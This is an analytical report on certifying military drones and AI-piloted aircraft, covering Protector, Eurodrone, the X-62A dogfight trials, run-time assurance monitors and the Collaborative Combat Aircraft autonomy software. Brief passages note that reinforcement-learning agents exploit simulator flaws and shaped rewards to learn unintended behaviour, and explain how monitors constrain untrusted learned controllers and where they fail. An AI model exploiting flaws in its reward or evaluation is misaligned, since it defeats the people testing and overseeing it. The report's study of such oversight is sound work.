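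Officials base their case for the Protector's safety on its certificate and on the claim that General Atomics designed it for civil airspace from the start. This at least partly answers the point about crashes, because most of the drones that had crashed had never gone through such a process. It doesn't address the complaint about secrecy. Greet observed that official comment on the Protector's missions over the Middle East was sparse, as it had been for the Reaper's. Unless the RAF publishes how many hours the aircraft fly and how often something goes wrong, outsiders can't tell whether the Protector is meeting its target.

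No Protector crash appears to have become public by early December 2026. This is only mildly reassuring, because with so few in service for so short a time, even an aircraft that barely met NATO's combined limit would probably not have had a catastrophic failure yet.

### Eurodrone and the second engine

From the beginning, the four Eurodrone partners also wanted an aircraft that could fly in civil airspace. They signed a contract worth about €7.1 billion with Airbus in February 2022 through OCCAR, which manages joint European arms programmes. Dassault of France and Leonardo of Italy are the main subcontractors. The contract covers development, initial support and 20 systems of three aircraft each. Germany planned to take 21 of the 60 aircraft, Italy 15, and France and Spain 12 each.

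The Eurodrone has two turboprop engines and weighs about 11 tonnes at take-off, roughly twice as much as a Protector. Germany in particular wanted the second engine so that the aircraft could fly safely over German towns. If one engine stops, the other can take the aircraft to an airfield.

But the Protector won its certificate with one engine. NATO requires that a drone stay controllable after its engine stops, until it reaches a forced-landing area. Its emergency electrical power must last through a glide from maximum altitude to sea level, plus the time the crew needs to notice the failure and react. From 20,000 feet, an aircraft that glides 15 metres for every metre it descends can travel about 50 nautical miles. That will often be enough to avoid a town, although the crew may lose the aircraft.

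A second engine therefore protects the aircraft more clearly than it protects the public. It can also save people, for example when an engine fails just after take-off and the aircraft is too low to glide anywhere. But two engines add weight and maintenance, and roughly double the number of engine failures. The extra weight requires a bigger wing and more fuel, which add further weight. Before the contract, critics in the French parliament complained that the Eurodrone was becoming too heavy and too expensive to export easily.

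Eurodrone was behind schedule before it formally began. In 2018 Airbus hoped to fly a prototype in early 2023 and deliver aircraft from about 2025, but by the time the partners signed, they expected the first deliveries around the end of the decade. The governments and companies had spent much of the intervening time negotiating over price, so the demands of civil airspace can explain only part of the delay.

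France has looked like the least committed partner. It had doubts about the price from early on, and in June 2025 its procurement agency signed agreements with several French companies to demonstrate cheaper long-endurance drones. Late that year the French press reported that the government was considering leaving the programme. If one partner left, the others would have to pay more of the fixed costs. If development cost €3 billion, for example, the share per aircraft would rise from €50 million for 60 aircraft to €62.5 million for the 48 remaining without France's 12.

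The war in Ukraine has also weakened the military case for the Eurodrone. The partners conceived it when European forces were flying surveillance missions over places like the Sahel, where opponents had few missiles. Its second engine does little to protect it from modern air defences.

### What certification cost and what it bought

General Atomics says it invested more than $500 million over 11 years in developing an aircraft that meets NATO's standard. That figure includes some design work and flight tests that the company would have had to pay for anyway. If it had sold only the RAF's 16 aircraft, the investment would come to about $31 million each, roughly the price of a fully equipped MQ-9B. Spread over the 100 aircraft the company had on order in 2026, it comes to about $5 million each. Certification is therefore much more affordable for a type that many countries buy. It may also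 help sales, since a customer inside NATO can build on the British evidence.

The Eurodrone costs about €118 million per aircraft, compared with $30 million for an MQ-9B, but the Eurodrone figure includes development and support, while the MQ-9B figure is for the equipped aircraft. Airbus and its partners are also designing a new aircraft, whereas General Atomics started from the Reaper. The comparison still suggests that a second engine is an expensive way to get permission to fly over towns. It doesn't show how much of the Eurodrone's cost comes from the engine and how much from dividing the work among four countries.

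Designing for certification probably slowed the Protector down. More than four and a half years passed between its first flight and its certificate, and the RAF could not fly it freely at home until then. But some of the delay had other causes. The expected delivery of the last of the 16 aircraft slipped by about two years after the Protector was certified. The RAF had also planned to integrate Brimstone 3 in the last quarter of 2025, but the missile finished its tests in June 2026, and the NATO standard does not cover weapons.

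In return for certifying Protector, the RAF can keep its drones at Waddington, train with them over Britain and fly them to Cyprus without dismantling them. It can watch a Russian ship off the British coast with the same aircraft it uses over the Middle East. These are advantages for a country that expects to do a lot of surveillance near home, but they would have made little difference to the Reapers over Iran.

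The US Air Force may still need similar certification if its Massed Modular Aircraft are to fly themselves 8,000 nautical miles to a war. It took General Atomics and the RAF more than 12 years from the start of Protector's design to fly one a quarter of that distance through the civil airspace of four friendly countries.

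## The X-62A: testing machine-learning pilots in a real fighter

NATO's airworthiness standard rules out most aircraft flown by neural networks, which learn from examples or practice instead of following rules a programmer wrote. But since December 2022, the US Air Force has let neural networks fly the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 rebuilt for research, with pilots on board who can switch the software off.

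The flights began under Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme that DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, started in 2019. DARPA chose dogfighting, close-range combat between fighters, as its test problem. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed the programme, told Defense News (2024) that the main aim was to build trust in AI. Dogfighting is a reasonable place to start because pilots learn its basic manoeuvres before harder missions and mistakes show up within seconds.

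### Simulated dogfights in 2020

Before risking an aircraft, DARPA held a competition in a simulator. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the simulator around open-source flight software and ran the contest. Eight teams took part, including small companies, a university research institute and Lockheed Martin.

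APL's best program and Lockheed's both used reinforcement learning. In this method, a program, usually called an agent, tries an action, receives a reward or a penalty, and adjusts itself over many attempts to collect more reward. A simulator suits this training because it runs faster than real time and crashes do no damage.

APL supplied practice opponents of increasing difficulty. "Zombie" flew straight and level. A scripted agent recognised a few situations and picked a set response, such as slowing sharply to make a pursuer overshoot. The most advanced, AlphaMav0, learned by fighting stored copies of its earlier versions. Whenever it won often enough, the software added a copy of the current version to the collection. The software usually chose skilled opponents but sometimes chose weaker ones, so that the agent wouldn't learn tricks that beat only one kind of opponent.

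Lockheed's agent came second. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) explains that an agent did damage without firing a simulated gun, whenever its opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a two-degree cone extending from the agent's nose. The damage rate fell steadily with distance, so an opponent at 1,750 feet lost health half as fast as one at 500. A fight lasted up to five minutes, and an aircraft that dropped below 1,000 feet lost.

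An untrained network rarely points the aircraft's nose at the target, so it rarely receives a reward to learn from. Lockheed's engineers added smaller, more frequent rewards based on what experts consider good flying. This speeds up learning, but DeMay and colleagues warn that it can teach behaviour the designers didn't intend. Lockheed trained three networks for different parts of a fight and a fourth to choose among them. The chosen network set the controls 50 times a second.

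Johns Hopkins APL reported that the winning agent, from Heron Systems, beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 on 20 August 2020. Lockheed's agent also won 5–0 against a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course.

The pilots were at a disadvantage. The agents received their opponent's exact position, speed and attitude, while the pilots had to read and interpret similar information in a virtual-reality headset. The simulation also lacked rules on how "not to break the airplane", as Hefron told Air & Space Forces Magazine, so an agent could turn harder than a real F-16 can withstand. The scores are good evidence that a learned agent can outfly an expert in a simulation with perfect information, but only weak evidence that it could do so in a real fight.

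### From the simulator to a real F-16

DARPA had planned to try the ACE agents on small drones next, but skipped that step because the X-62A was available. This saved a year or more, according to its *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). Engineers can program the X-62A to handle like other types of aircraft, and a recent upgrade let outside software fly it.

In early December 2022, agents from APL and three companies (EpiSci, PhysicsAI and Shield AI) flew the aircraft over several days at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Their opponents and weapons were simulated. Hefron reported no major problems but "some differences" from the simulations. During this phase, two pilots sat in the aircraft and switched between agents to compare them.

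Developers had to teach the agents rules that the 2020 contest had left out. Some protected the aircraft by keeping it within its structural limits and away from the ground and other aircraft. Others came from combat training, such as the rule that a pilot must have a clear line of fire before shooting. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) quotes a Pentagon statement that the team trained and tested the agents on these rules "in advance of formal verification methods", meaning that the team had no mathematical proof that the agents would follow them. The Test Pilot School allowed an agent to fly only after it had routinely flown safely in simulation, according to Overt Defense's *First US Air Force AI Dogfights Focused On Safety, Confidence Building* (2024).

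The testers also had criteria for stopping a fight. One was a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet, according to Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*. That was ten times the minimum in the 2020 contest. The company describes "near-zero safety violations" as a top priority, which doesn't make clear whether any occurred.

The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 flights, an average of nearly 5,000 lines per flight (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*). The maker of a certified aircraft would normally have to produce new evidence for each change to such software. The X-62A team could move faster because the safety pilots could disconnect the AI by a means that did not depend on it.

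In September 2023 the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. The testers began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to attacks, and finished with nose-to-nose passes in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they would have been about 1.1 seconds from a collision had they been heading straight at each other. The safety pilots didn't have to switch off the AI during the dogfights, and Hefron said they hadn't needed to in the earlier flights either.

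The Pentagon counted 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, while Air & Space Forces Magazine reported 21 before these dogfights began, so it is unclear whether the 21 flights included them.

### Who won

Neither DARPA nor the Air Force Research Laboratory would say whether the human or the machine had won (Washington Times, 2024). The closest thing to a result is a remark by Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, in December 2023. After a DARPA briefing on fights between crewed and uncrewed aircraft, he said the AI "wins routinely with the way they structured the test". He may have meant simulations, real flights or both. The structure of the test also matters a lot, because an air force learns much less from a win by an agent that receives its opponent's position over a data link than from a win by one that has to find the opponent itself.

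The secrecy has a plausible military reason, since a list of wins and losses would help an opponent, but it leaves public evidence that is almost entirely about safety. The flights showed that learned agents could fly hard manoeuvres near another aircraft without a pilot having to step in. Fortune (2024) reported that Kendall was confident enough to ride in the front seat during a later dogfight.

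Kendall also argued that a side that keeps a human "in the loop" will lose, because a person needs a few tenths of a second to act and the AI needs a microsecond. He is right about speed in a close fight, where two jets closing at 1,200 miles per hour get more than 500 feet nearer in three tenths of a second. But this mainly supports letting software fly the aircraft. In the X-62A tests, people had picked the opponent before the fight began, and nobody had to tell an enemy from an airliner. A commander could let software do the flying and still choose the target, at least when there was time to choose beforehand.

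### Why certification fits a neural network badly

DO-178, the civil software standard, calls for developers to trace each requirement to code. If an aircraft must stay above 10,000 feet, for example, an inspector can find the line in an ordinary program that compares the altitude with 10,000. A neural network has no such line, because its code multiplies and adds long lists of numbers, called weights, and its behaviour depends on all of them together.

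Lockheed's 2020 networks each had one layer of 12,288 artificial neurons. A network that size with, for example, 30 inputs and four outputs has about 418,000 weights. Training sets all of them, and no single weight represents an altitude such as 10,000 feet.

DO-178's tests of every decision in the code are also much less useful for a neural network. The code that runs the network may contain hardly any decisions, so a few inputs could cover all of it while showing almost nothing about how the aircraft flies.

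It is also hard to establish the limits of a network's behavior outside its training conditions. The network produces a command even for an input unlike any in its training, and that command may be dangerous. Testing every case is impractical. If 20 quantities describe a fight and each can take ten values, there are 10^20 combinations, and a computer checking a million a second would need about three million years. The network could still fail between the tested values. Researchers have proved some properties of neural networks, but *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) notes that the networks' complexity often prevents rigorous guarantees.

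Updates make these problems worse because retraining may change every weight. An agent that learns to stop diving too steeply may also become worse at avoiding other aircraft.

Civil aviation bodies are trying to replace some of the missing evidence. EASA published guidance in March 2024 that focuses on the data and training rather than the code. Under it, developers define the conditions in which the system will work, show that their data cover those conditions, and test the trained network on data it was not trained on. The guidance covers AI that assists people or works alongside them, and leaves more independent systems for later. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on turning this approach into formal rules. At the time, SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, were still drafting a joint standard on developing such systems, known as ARP6983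 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe.

These efforts concentrate on networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. To test a network that recognises runways, for example, people can label thousands of pictures and count its mistakes. A dogfight has no comparable set of correct answers. An agent trained by reinforcement learning may choose a turn no instructor would have chosen, and that turn could be brilliant or reckless. The civil rules will probably help with cameras and navigation long before they help with anything like the X-62A's pilot.

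### Run-time assurance, step by step

Run-time assurance avoids some of these problems by putting a simpler system between the network and the aircraft's controls. Engineers prove that the simpler system will step in when necessary, so they don't have to prove that the network is safe.

Fighters already use the idea to protect human pilots. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Auto GCAS, which Hobbs and colleagues use as their main example, would work the same way if a neural network were flying.

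The untrusted controller first proposes a command. A monitor receives the command and measurements of the aircraft's height, speed and attitude, and checks whether the aircraft is still in the safe set, the conditions from which it can recover. A switching rule then determines which controller flies the aircraft. If the aircraft is well inside the safe set, the untrusted controller's command goes through unchanged. If it is close to the edge, a backup controller takes over and flies a simple manoeuvre that engineers have tested thoroughly.

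The safe set is smaller than the set of conditions the rules allow. Suppose an aircraft must stay above 10,000 feet. At 12,000 feet in a steep dive, it has not broken the rule but may no longer be able to avoid breaking it, so the monitor has to act while the aircraft can still pull out of the dive in time.

Suppose the aircraft is diving at 800 feet per second, or about 475 knots. The backup takes two seconds to react and roll the wings level, then pulls up at 5 g. Gravity cancels about 1 g of that, leaving roughly 4 g to bend the flight path upwards. The radius of the curve is the speed squared divided by the acceleration, or 800² / (4 × 32.2), which is about 4,970 feet. During the pull-up, the aircraft loses height equal to that radius multiplied by (1 − cosine of the dive angle). The table adds the height lost in the first two seconds and a 500-foot margin, and assumes the speed stays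 constant.

| Dive angle | Lost in first two seconds | Lost in pull-up | Total loss | Backup takes over at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 410 ft | 170 ft | 580 ft | 11,080 ft |
| 30° | 800 ft | 670 ft | 1,470 ft | 11,970 ft |
| 60° | 1,390 ft | 2,480 ft | 3,870 ft | 14,370 ft |

An agent in a 60-degree dive at 15,000 feet would still have control. Less than a second later, the aircraft would pass 14,370 feet and the backup would take over. The aircraft would stop descending at about 10,500 feet. Taking over at 12,000 feet would have been too late for this dive, although an agent in a 30-degree dive could still have been flying normally at that altitude.

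The monitor must check often because the aircraft falls about 690 feet every second in the steep dive. With only one check a second, the aircraft could use up the whole margin between checks. Designers also have to decide when the backup should return control. If it does so as soon as the aircraft is barely safe, the agent may dive again and the two controllers may alternate rapidly. Auto GCAS holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the ground. The Reaper crash at Kanoya shows how dangerous a badly handled return of control can be.

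A monitor that steps in too early is also a problem. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off. The designers of Auto GCAS ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions, and blocked it from acting during landing and aerial refuelling. A neural network won't respond to unnecessary interventions by turning off its monitor, but frequent interruptions during a fight could still get the aircraft shot down.

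The Boeing 777 uses a related arrangement, according to *Certified Control* (2021). It has a complex controller and a second one, based on the simpler control laws of the 747, that keeps the aircraft within the limits of the older design. Engineers must usually verify the backup in advance, but Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues showed in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) that checks during operation can replace that proof. In their case study, groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions, even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

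### What a monitor cannot catch

Run-time assurance only works if someone can define "unsafe" in terms the monitor can measure, such as height, speed or distance from another aircraft. The limit can also be the edge of a permitted area, so a monitor could stop an aircraft from leaving a test range or block weapon use outside an approved zone.

The monitor can't check whether the aircraft is attacking the right target. An agent could approach an airliner smoothly, at a legal height and with a clear line of fire, and the monitor would detect no violation. To catch the mistake, the monitor would need its own reliable way to identify aircraft. If engineers had a simple and trustworthy way to do that, they would probably already use it to choose the target. Run-time assurance is therefore much more useful for flight autonomy than for the decision to use force.

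The monitor also depends on its sensors. If the altimeter reads 3,000 feet too high, the backup will start its pull-up 3,000 feet too low. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends the approach to perception, so that a simpler, verifiable system helps check what a learned one detects. This is promising for obstacles, which a system can detect without knowing exactly what they are, but it would be harder to use for identifying an enemy.

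Two safety rules can also conflict. For example, a pull-up that avoids the ground may send the aircraft into another one above it. Designers can add rules for such cases, but each one makes the monitor more complicated and harder to verify. Hobbs and colleagues advise against run-time assurance when a simple controller could do the whole job.

### How many hours would prove it

If engineers can't inspect a network, they could fly it and count the failures, but showing that the failure rate is low takes many flight hours. If failures occur at a constant rate of *r* per hour, the chance of seeing none in *n* hours is e^(−rn). The highest rate still reasonably consistent with no failures can be taken as the one that makes this chance 5 per cent. Then *rn* is about 3, so the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n* per hour.

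After 300 hours without a failure, testers can therefore claim a failure rate below one in 100 hours. To claim a rate below one per million hours, NATO's limit for each kind of catastrophic failure, they need about three million hours without a failure. One aircraft flying day and night would take more than 340 years. A fleet of 100, each flying 1,000 hours a year, would take 30 years. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 million hours. The limit for civil airliners is one per billion hours, which would take three billion hours of testing.

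The X-62A made far too few flights to establish that its software rarely fails. If the 21 flights averaged an hour and a half, they totaled about 32 hours, and even a perfect record over that time would be consistent with one failure every ten or eleven hours. This estimate is generous because it assumes that the same software flew every time. The team used several agents and kept changing the code, so the agent that flew against the F-16 in September 2023 had a much shorter record.

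Run-time assurance can reduce the number of test hours needed. Suppose the agent heads for the ground once in 20,000 hours, and the backup saves the aircraft 98 per cent of the time, the reliability Hobbs and colleagues give for Auto GCAS. The aircraft would then hit the ground once in a million hours. Testers would need about 60,000 hours without a dangerous dive to support the 20,000-hour figure, and about 150 successful recoveries in a row to support the 98 per cent figure. That is still a large programme, but a fleet of 100 could complete it in months. The calculation fails if one fault affects both the agent and the backup, such as a bad altimeter that gives both the wrong height.

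The formula also holds only if the future resembles the test, and no number of peacetime hours can guarantee that. An enemy will look for situations the agent handles badly. If an enemy pilot finds a manoeuvre that makes the agent turn the wrong way, other pilots will copy it, and an extremely rare failure may start to happen every day.

### How far simulation can fill the gap

Simulation can provide the necessary hours. Hefron said the agents had learned from "billions" of virtual runs, Overt Defense reported. A billion five-minute fights would come to about 83 million hours, nearly 28 times the three million needed. A clean record in those fights would be enough evidence if the simulator were perfect and the agent had stopped learning before they began.

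A simulator contains only the causes of failure that its designers put into it. Simulated hours can put an upper limit on the estimated rate of failures from bad tactics or poor control, but they are no evidence about a loose connector or a sensor error nobody modelled. If unmodelled faults like these cause one crash in 10,000 flight hours, another billion simulated hours will not reveal it. Learning agents add to the problem because they may exploit errors in the simulation. The simulator used in 2020 did not model structural damage, so the agents could exceed an F-16's structural limits without penalty.

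Simulation is better at finding faults than at proving there are none. Testers can start thousands of fights close to the ground or fail a sensor at the worst moment, which they could never do safely in the air. One simulated crash is useful even if the simulator is imperfect. Testers can also use their few flight hours to check the simulator. If an agent flies the same turn in the simulator and in the aircraft and the paths match, the simulated hours deserve more weight. The X-62A suits this work because the team could land, change the software and fly again quickly.

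Simulated and real flights can also be combined to test people. To find out whether pilots trusted an agent, ACE put sensors in the cockpits of L-29 training jets and measured the pilots' physical reactions while the agent flew and they managed a wider battle. Pilots will keep interrupting an agent they trust too little, but may not notice when it goes wrong if they trust it too much.

### Later flights in Sweden and the United States

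In 2023 the X-62A's agents fought at close range and didn't have to find their opponent. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, notes that the aircraft had not used real sensors or faced jamming or a truly uncooperative opponent. Later tests have begun to address the lack of real sensors.

Between 28 May and 3 June 2025, the Swedish manufacturer Saab and the German company Helsing tested air combat at longer range. Helsing's agent, Centaur, flew a Gripen E fighter three times with a safety pilot on board. According to Saab, it manoeuvred for missile shots beyond visual range and signalled to the pilot when to fire. On the third flight the opponent was a real Gripen D. The Gripen E keeps its mission software separate from its flight-critical software, as the Protector does, which made it easier to add an experimental agent to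 a front-line fighter. The pilot still decided whether to fire, although a pilot who gets used to good advice may stop questioning it.

In April 2026 the X-62A intercepted aircraft that it tracked with its own infrared pod, which detects heat. Agents made 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to D'Urso (2026), in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*. The target was a T-38 training jet, as Ryan (2026) reports in *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*. Even if every attempt succeeded, 27 are too few to rule out a failure rate of about one in ten. The main advance was that the agent had to work from imperfect measurements. An air force is also more likely to want a drone to find and reach an aircraft than to fight one with guns. But the testers had supplied the target, so the flights did not test whether the agent could tell a hostile aircraft from a harmless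 one.

Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes a parallel set of tests of another developer's agent and of stronger safety rules, which are meant to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their users. Such rules could make it easier to try unfamiliar software, since the limits would apply no matter who wrote it.

The Air Force also wanted more than one test aircraft. Under a programme called VENOM, it has been converting standard F-16s at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that the first tests came two years after the conversions began. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent was controlling one of the jets in flight. A pilot can switch between human and AI control, and engineers didn't have to change the aircraft's core software. Several similar aircraft can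 collect flight hours much faster than the X-62A alone if they fly the same version of an agent for long enough.

DARPA plans to use the VENOM jets for its follow-on programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), which deals with several aircraft fighting beyond visual range. AIR's agents must cope with incomplete information and conditions that change after training. DARPA intends the results to help programmes such as the Collaborative Combat Aircraft. Brigadier General James Valpiani, who ran AIR when the VENOM flights began, said that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI would perform and whether people could trust it in war.

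The move to several aircraft makes testing harder. Four aircraft form six pairs that could collide, compared with one pair in a duel, and an agent may behave well with one partner and badly with another. At long range there is usually more time for a person to intervene, but the pilot depends on sensors to identify the target. A safety pilot can notice a dive toward the ground much more easily than an agent's misreading of a radar track.

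The X-62A is due to receive a radar and more computing power. InternetUA's *Американський винищувач із ШІ готують до нових випробувань* (2026) reported that researchers at a symposium in August 2026 offered more than 30 proposals for its flights in fiscal 2027 and 2028. The organisers had planned to choose three.

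## Collaborative Combat Aircraft: buying the aircraft and its autonomy software separately

On 17 June 2026 the US Air Force ordered two types of Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), General Atomics' FQ-42A and Anduril's FQ-44A. These jet drones are meant to fly alongside its crewed fighters. Three companies were still competing to write the software that will control how the drones carry out a mission, and the Air Force expects to make its final choice in summer 2027. A CCA has no pilot on board who can switch off misbehaving software, as the X-62A did.

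### What the drones are for

The pilot of a crewed fighter gives a CCA a task, and the drone works out how to do it. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025) lists air-to-air combat, ground strikes, jamming and surveillance among the possible tasks. The first batch, Increment 1, is for air superiority and has a combat radius of 700 nautical miles, as Mehta and Marrow reported in *Air Force picks General Atomics, Anduril to build first CCA drone wingmen* (2026).

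Combat radius is how far an aircraft can fly from its base, fight and return without refuelling. Taiwan is within 700 nautical miles of Okinawa but about 1,500 from Guam, so in a war over Taiwan the drones would need bases that Chinese missiles can easily reach. The Air Force hopes to make those bases harder to destroy by spreading aircraft over many small ones.

The Air Force has assumed in its planning that it will pair two CCAs with each of about 500 advanced fighters. An F-35 usually carries four air-to-air missiles internally, so two drones with two missiles each would double the number its pilot can fire. The drones could also fly ahead and take the first risk. General Wilsbach, the chief of staff, has argued that they would confuse an enemy, who would have to decide which of many targets to fire at. That only works if the drones are too dangerous to ignore.

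The Air Force also expects to save money by training largely in simulators, so the drones fly less and wear out more slowly. But it would then learn less about how reliable they are. If 150 drones each flew 50 hours a year, a year without a crash would still be consistent with an average rate of one crash every 2,500 hours.

### From five bidders to two aircraft

In January 2024 the Air Force hired five companies to design CCAs, and in April it chose Anduril and General Atomics over Boeing, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman to build prototypes. Anduril's aircraft, the Fury, came from a small company it had bought the year before. General Atomics started from an experimental drone, the XQ-67A, whose design favoured endurance over speed and agility. The Air Force had also hired five software companies, but an official declined to name them for security reasons (Albon, *Air Force picks five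 firms to build autonomy package for drone wingmen*, 2024).

General Atomics flew its prototype, the YFQ-42A, on 27 August 2025. Anduril announced the first flight of its YFQ-44A in October.

The Air Force invited all five original bidders to compete again for the production contracts and chose the same two. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who runs the programme, told reporters that this was a new competition, not a continuation of the 2024 contracts. The production contracts cover the first three lots, but he did not say how many aircraft each company would build. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*, the service awarded them four months early and called the designs "ready for full-scale manufacturing".

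Ryan (2026) reported in *Air Force CCA Aircraft Move Into Early Production* that Anduril finished the first Fury from its Ohio factory on 27 July, after 126 days of work. The line can produce up to 150 a year. Trevithick (2026) reported in *General Atomics FQ-42 CCA Drone Production Ramp Up* that General Atomics has brought in Spirit Defense to help build the FQ-42. Boeing, which lost the competition twice, owns Spirit Defense and will therefore earn some money from the programme.

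Increment 2 is a separate competition. The Air Force gave nine companies early contracts in late 2025 without naming them. It first considered a stealthier and more sophisticated aircraft, but in wargames, large numbers of simple drones appeared more useful in the Pacific. By November 2025, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink was leaning towards something cheaper (Tirpak 2025, *Collaborative Combat Aircraft Missions Come into Focus*). Up to six designs could advance, and the companies could finish refining their concepts by May 2027 (Novelly 2026, *Up to six designs could move ahead in Air Force's next robot-wingman*). Northrop Grumman has already flown a possible contender (Rogoway 2026, *Northrop Grumman's Talon Blue Collaborative Combat Aircraft Has Flown*).

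### How many and at what price

The planned number and the price have both changed. In March 2026 the general overseeing the programme said officials were revising their estimates, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Revisiting Production Goals for CCA with Eye Toward 'Scale'*. The September price comes from Defense Daily's *Meink Directs MMA Acceleration, USAF Eyes $10 Million Unit Cost*.

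| When | Planned number | Price per aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Over 100 on order or delivered in Increment 1; 1,000 to 2,000 in the long term | About a third of an F-35 |
| March 2026 | Under review | Estimates from $5 million to $30 million |
| June 2026 | At least 150 by the end of the decade | Under $30 million |
| September 2026 | 500 by 2032 | $20 million for the air vehicle |

The September figure is for the "air vehicle", which may leave out equipment or software that the June comparison included, so the price may not have fallen by a third between the two months. Helfrich said in June that the actual cost was classified but that the Air Force was meeting its target of a third of the cost of an F-35. Mehta and Marrow noted that a recent F-35A cost about $82.5 million, and a third of that is $27.5 million.

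The target of 500 would require much faster production. If the Air Force had 150 CCAs at the end of 2030, it would need another 175 a year to reach 500 by the end of 2032. Anduril's factory could build most of those if it ran at full capacity, but suppliers would also have to produce engines, radars and missiles fast enough.

Congress enacted $891 million for the programme in fiscal 2026, and the Air Force requested $1.43 billion for fiscal 2027, according to Army Recognition's *US Air Force to purchase 150 Collaborative Combat Aircraft by 2031* (2026). Mehta and Marrow describe the $1.4 billion as development money. DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026) reports that the Air Force requested another $996.5 million to start buying aircraft and $150 million for advance procurement, which usually pays for parts that take a long time to make.

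The $996.5 million would buy 33 aircraft at $30 million each, or about 50 at $20 million, if none of it went to spare parts or support. Helfrich said the first lot could begin as soon as Congress provided the money. On 1 December DefenseScoop still described the funding as a request.

### One command, two suppliers

The company that builds a CCA also supplies its flight autonomy, the software that keeps it flying safely. Another company can supply the mission autonomy, which decides how to carry out a task. *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that the Air Force calls this arrangement "software sold separately". The two kinds of software communicate through the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), a set of software interfaces that the government owns.

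The Air Force wants to avoid vendor lock, in which only the original supplier can change a system and can therefore charge almost anything to do so. If the government owns the interface, it can replace disappointing mission software without replacing the aircraft.

Suppose a fighter pilot sees a hostile aircraft 60 nautical miles away and orders a CCA to intercept it. In one simplified version, the pilot selects the target on a display and presses a button. The fighter's software turns this into a message that identifies the target, the task and any limits, such as an area the drone must not enter. A data link carries the message to the drone, where the mission software chooses an approach, such as flying in from the north at 35,000 feet with the radar off.

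The mission software sends requests through the standard interface, for example to turn to a certain heading and climb to a certain height, but it can't move the rudder or throttle itself. The flight software checks each request against what the aircraft can do at its current speed, weight and fuel level, then moves the controls. It reports the result to the mission software, which adjusts its plan and notifies the pilot when the drone is in position. The U.S. Air Force's account of the July 2026 missile test, *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, emphasised that people kept oversight of weapon release. Directive 3000.09 sets the policy for reviewing how the weapon functions work.

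The flight software's reports back to the mission software matter as much as the mission software's requests. Suppose the mission software requests a 6 g turn at 500 knots, but the flight software allows only 5 g because the aircraft is heavy with fuel. The turn radius is then about 1,380 metres instead of 1,140, so after half a circle the drone is roughly 470 metres from where the mission software predicted. The mission software can plan around the limit if the flight software reports it, but otherwise the drone could fly into the path of another.

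When one company changes its software, the others still have some checking to do. The division of work implies roughly these duties:

| What changes | What the airframe maker must show | What the mission software company must show | What the Air Force must test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission software | The flight software still refuses unsafe requests | Its messages fit the interface and its tactics work in simulation | The new program on both aircraft types |
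| Flight software | The aircraft is safe to fly and still responds correctly to standard requests | Its plans still match how the aircraft flies | Flight safety, then a sample of missions |
| The interface | The aircraft handles the new messages | The program handles the new messages | Every pairing in use |

Keeping mission and flight software separate saves the most work when only the mission software changes. If the flight software still enforces the aircraft's limits, Shield AI can improve the FQ-42A's tactics without General Atomics having to prove again that the aircraft can land safely. But as with run-time assurance, the flight software can't check whether the drone is chasing the right aircraft.

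A common interface also can't guarantee that two programs will work well together. Both may use the correct message format, while one sends requests too quickly or is designed for faster acceleration than the aircraft can achieve. The Air Force must therefore test the actual pairings of aircraft and mission program. Two aircraft types and three mission programs make six pairings, or 24 if two versions of each aircraft and program are in use at once. A good reason to choose a single mission program is that it would reduce those 24 pairings to eight.

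The Air Force plans to buy the autonomy software for its Collaborative Combat Aircraft separately from the aircraft. In June it gave Anduril, Shield AI and Collins Aerospace six months to develop their software as far as possible. It will then keep one or two of the companies for another six months, and the winner's software must be ready for initial operations by the end of that period, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Since both aircraft designs are going into production, the winning software will presumably have to fly both.

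That could be awkward for Anduril, which builds one of the aircraft, the Fury, and is competing to supply the software. If it wins, General Atomics will have to help a direct rival's software fly the FQ-42A; otherwise, another company's software will fly the Fury. The reference architecture should limit how much the rivals have to reveal to each other, but they would still need to solve problems together when an aircraft and its software failed to work together.

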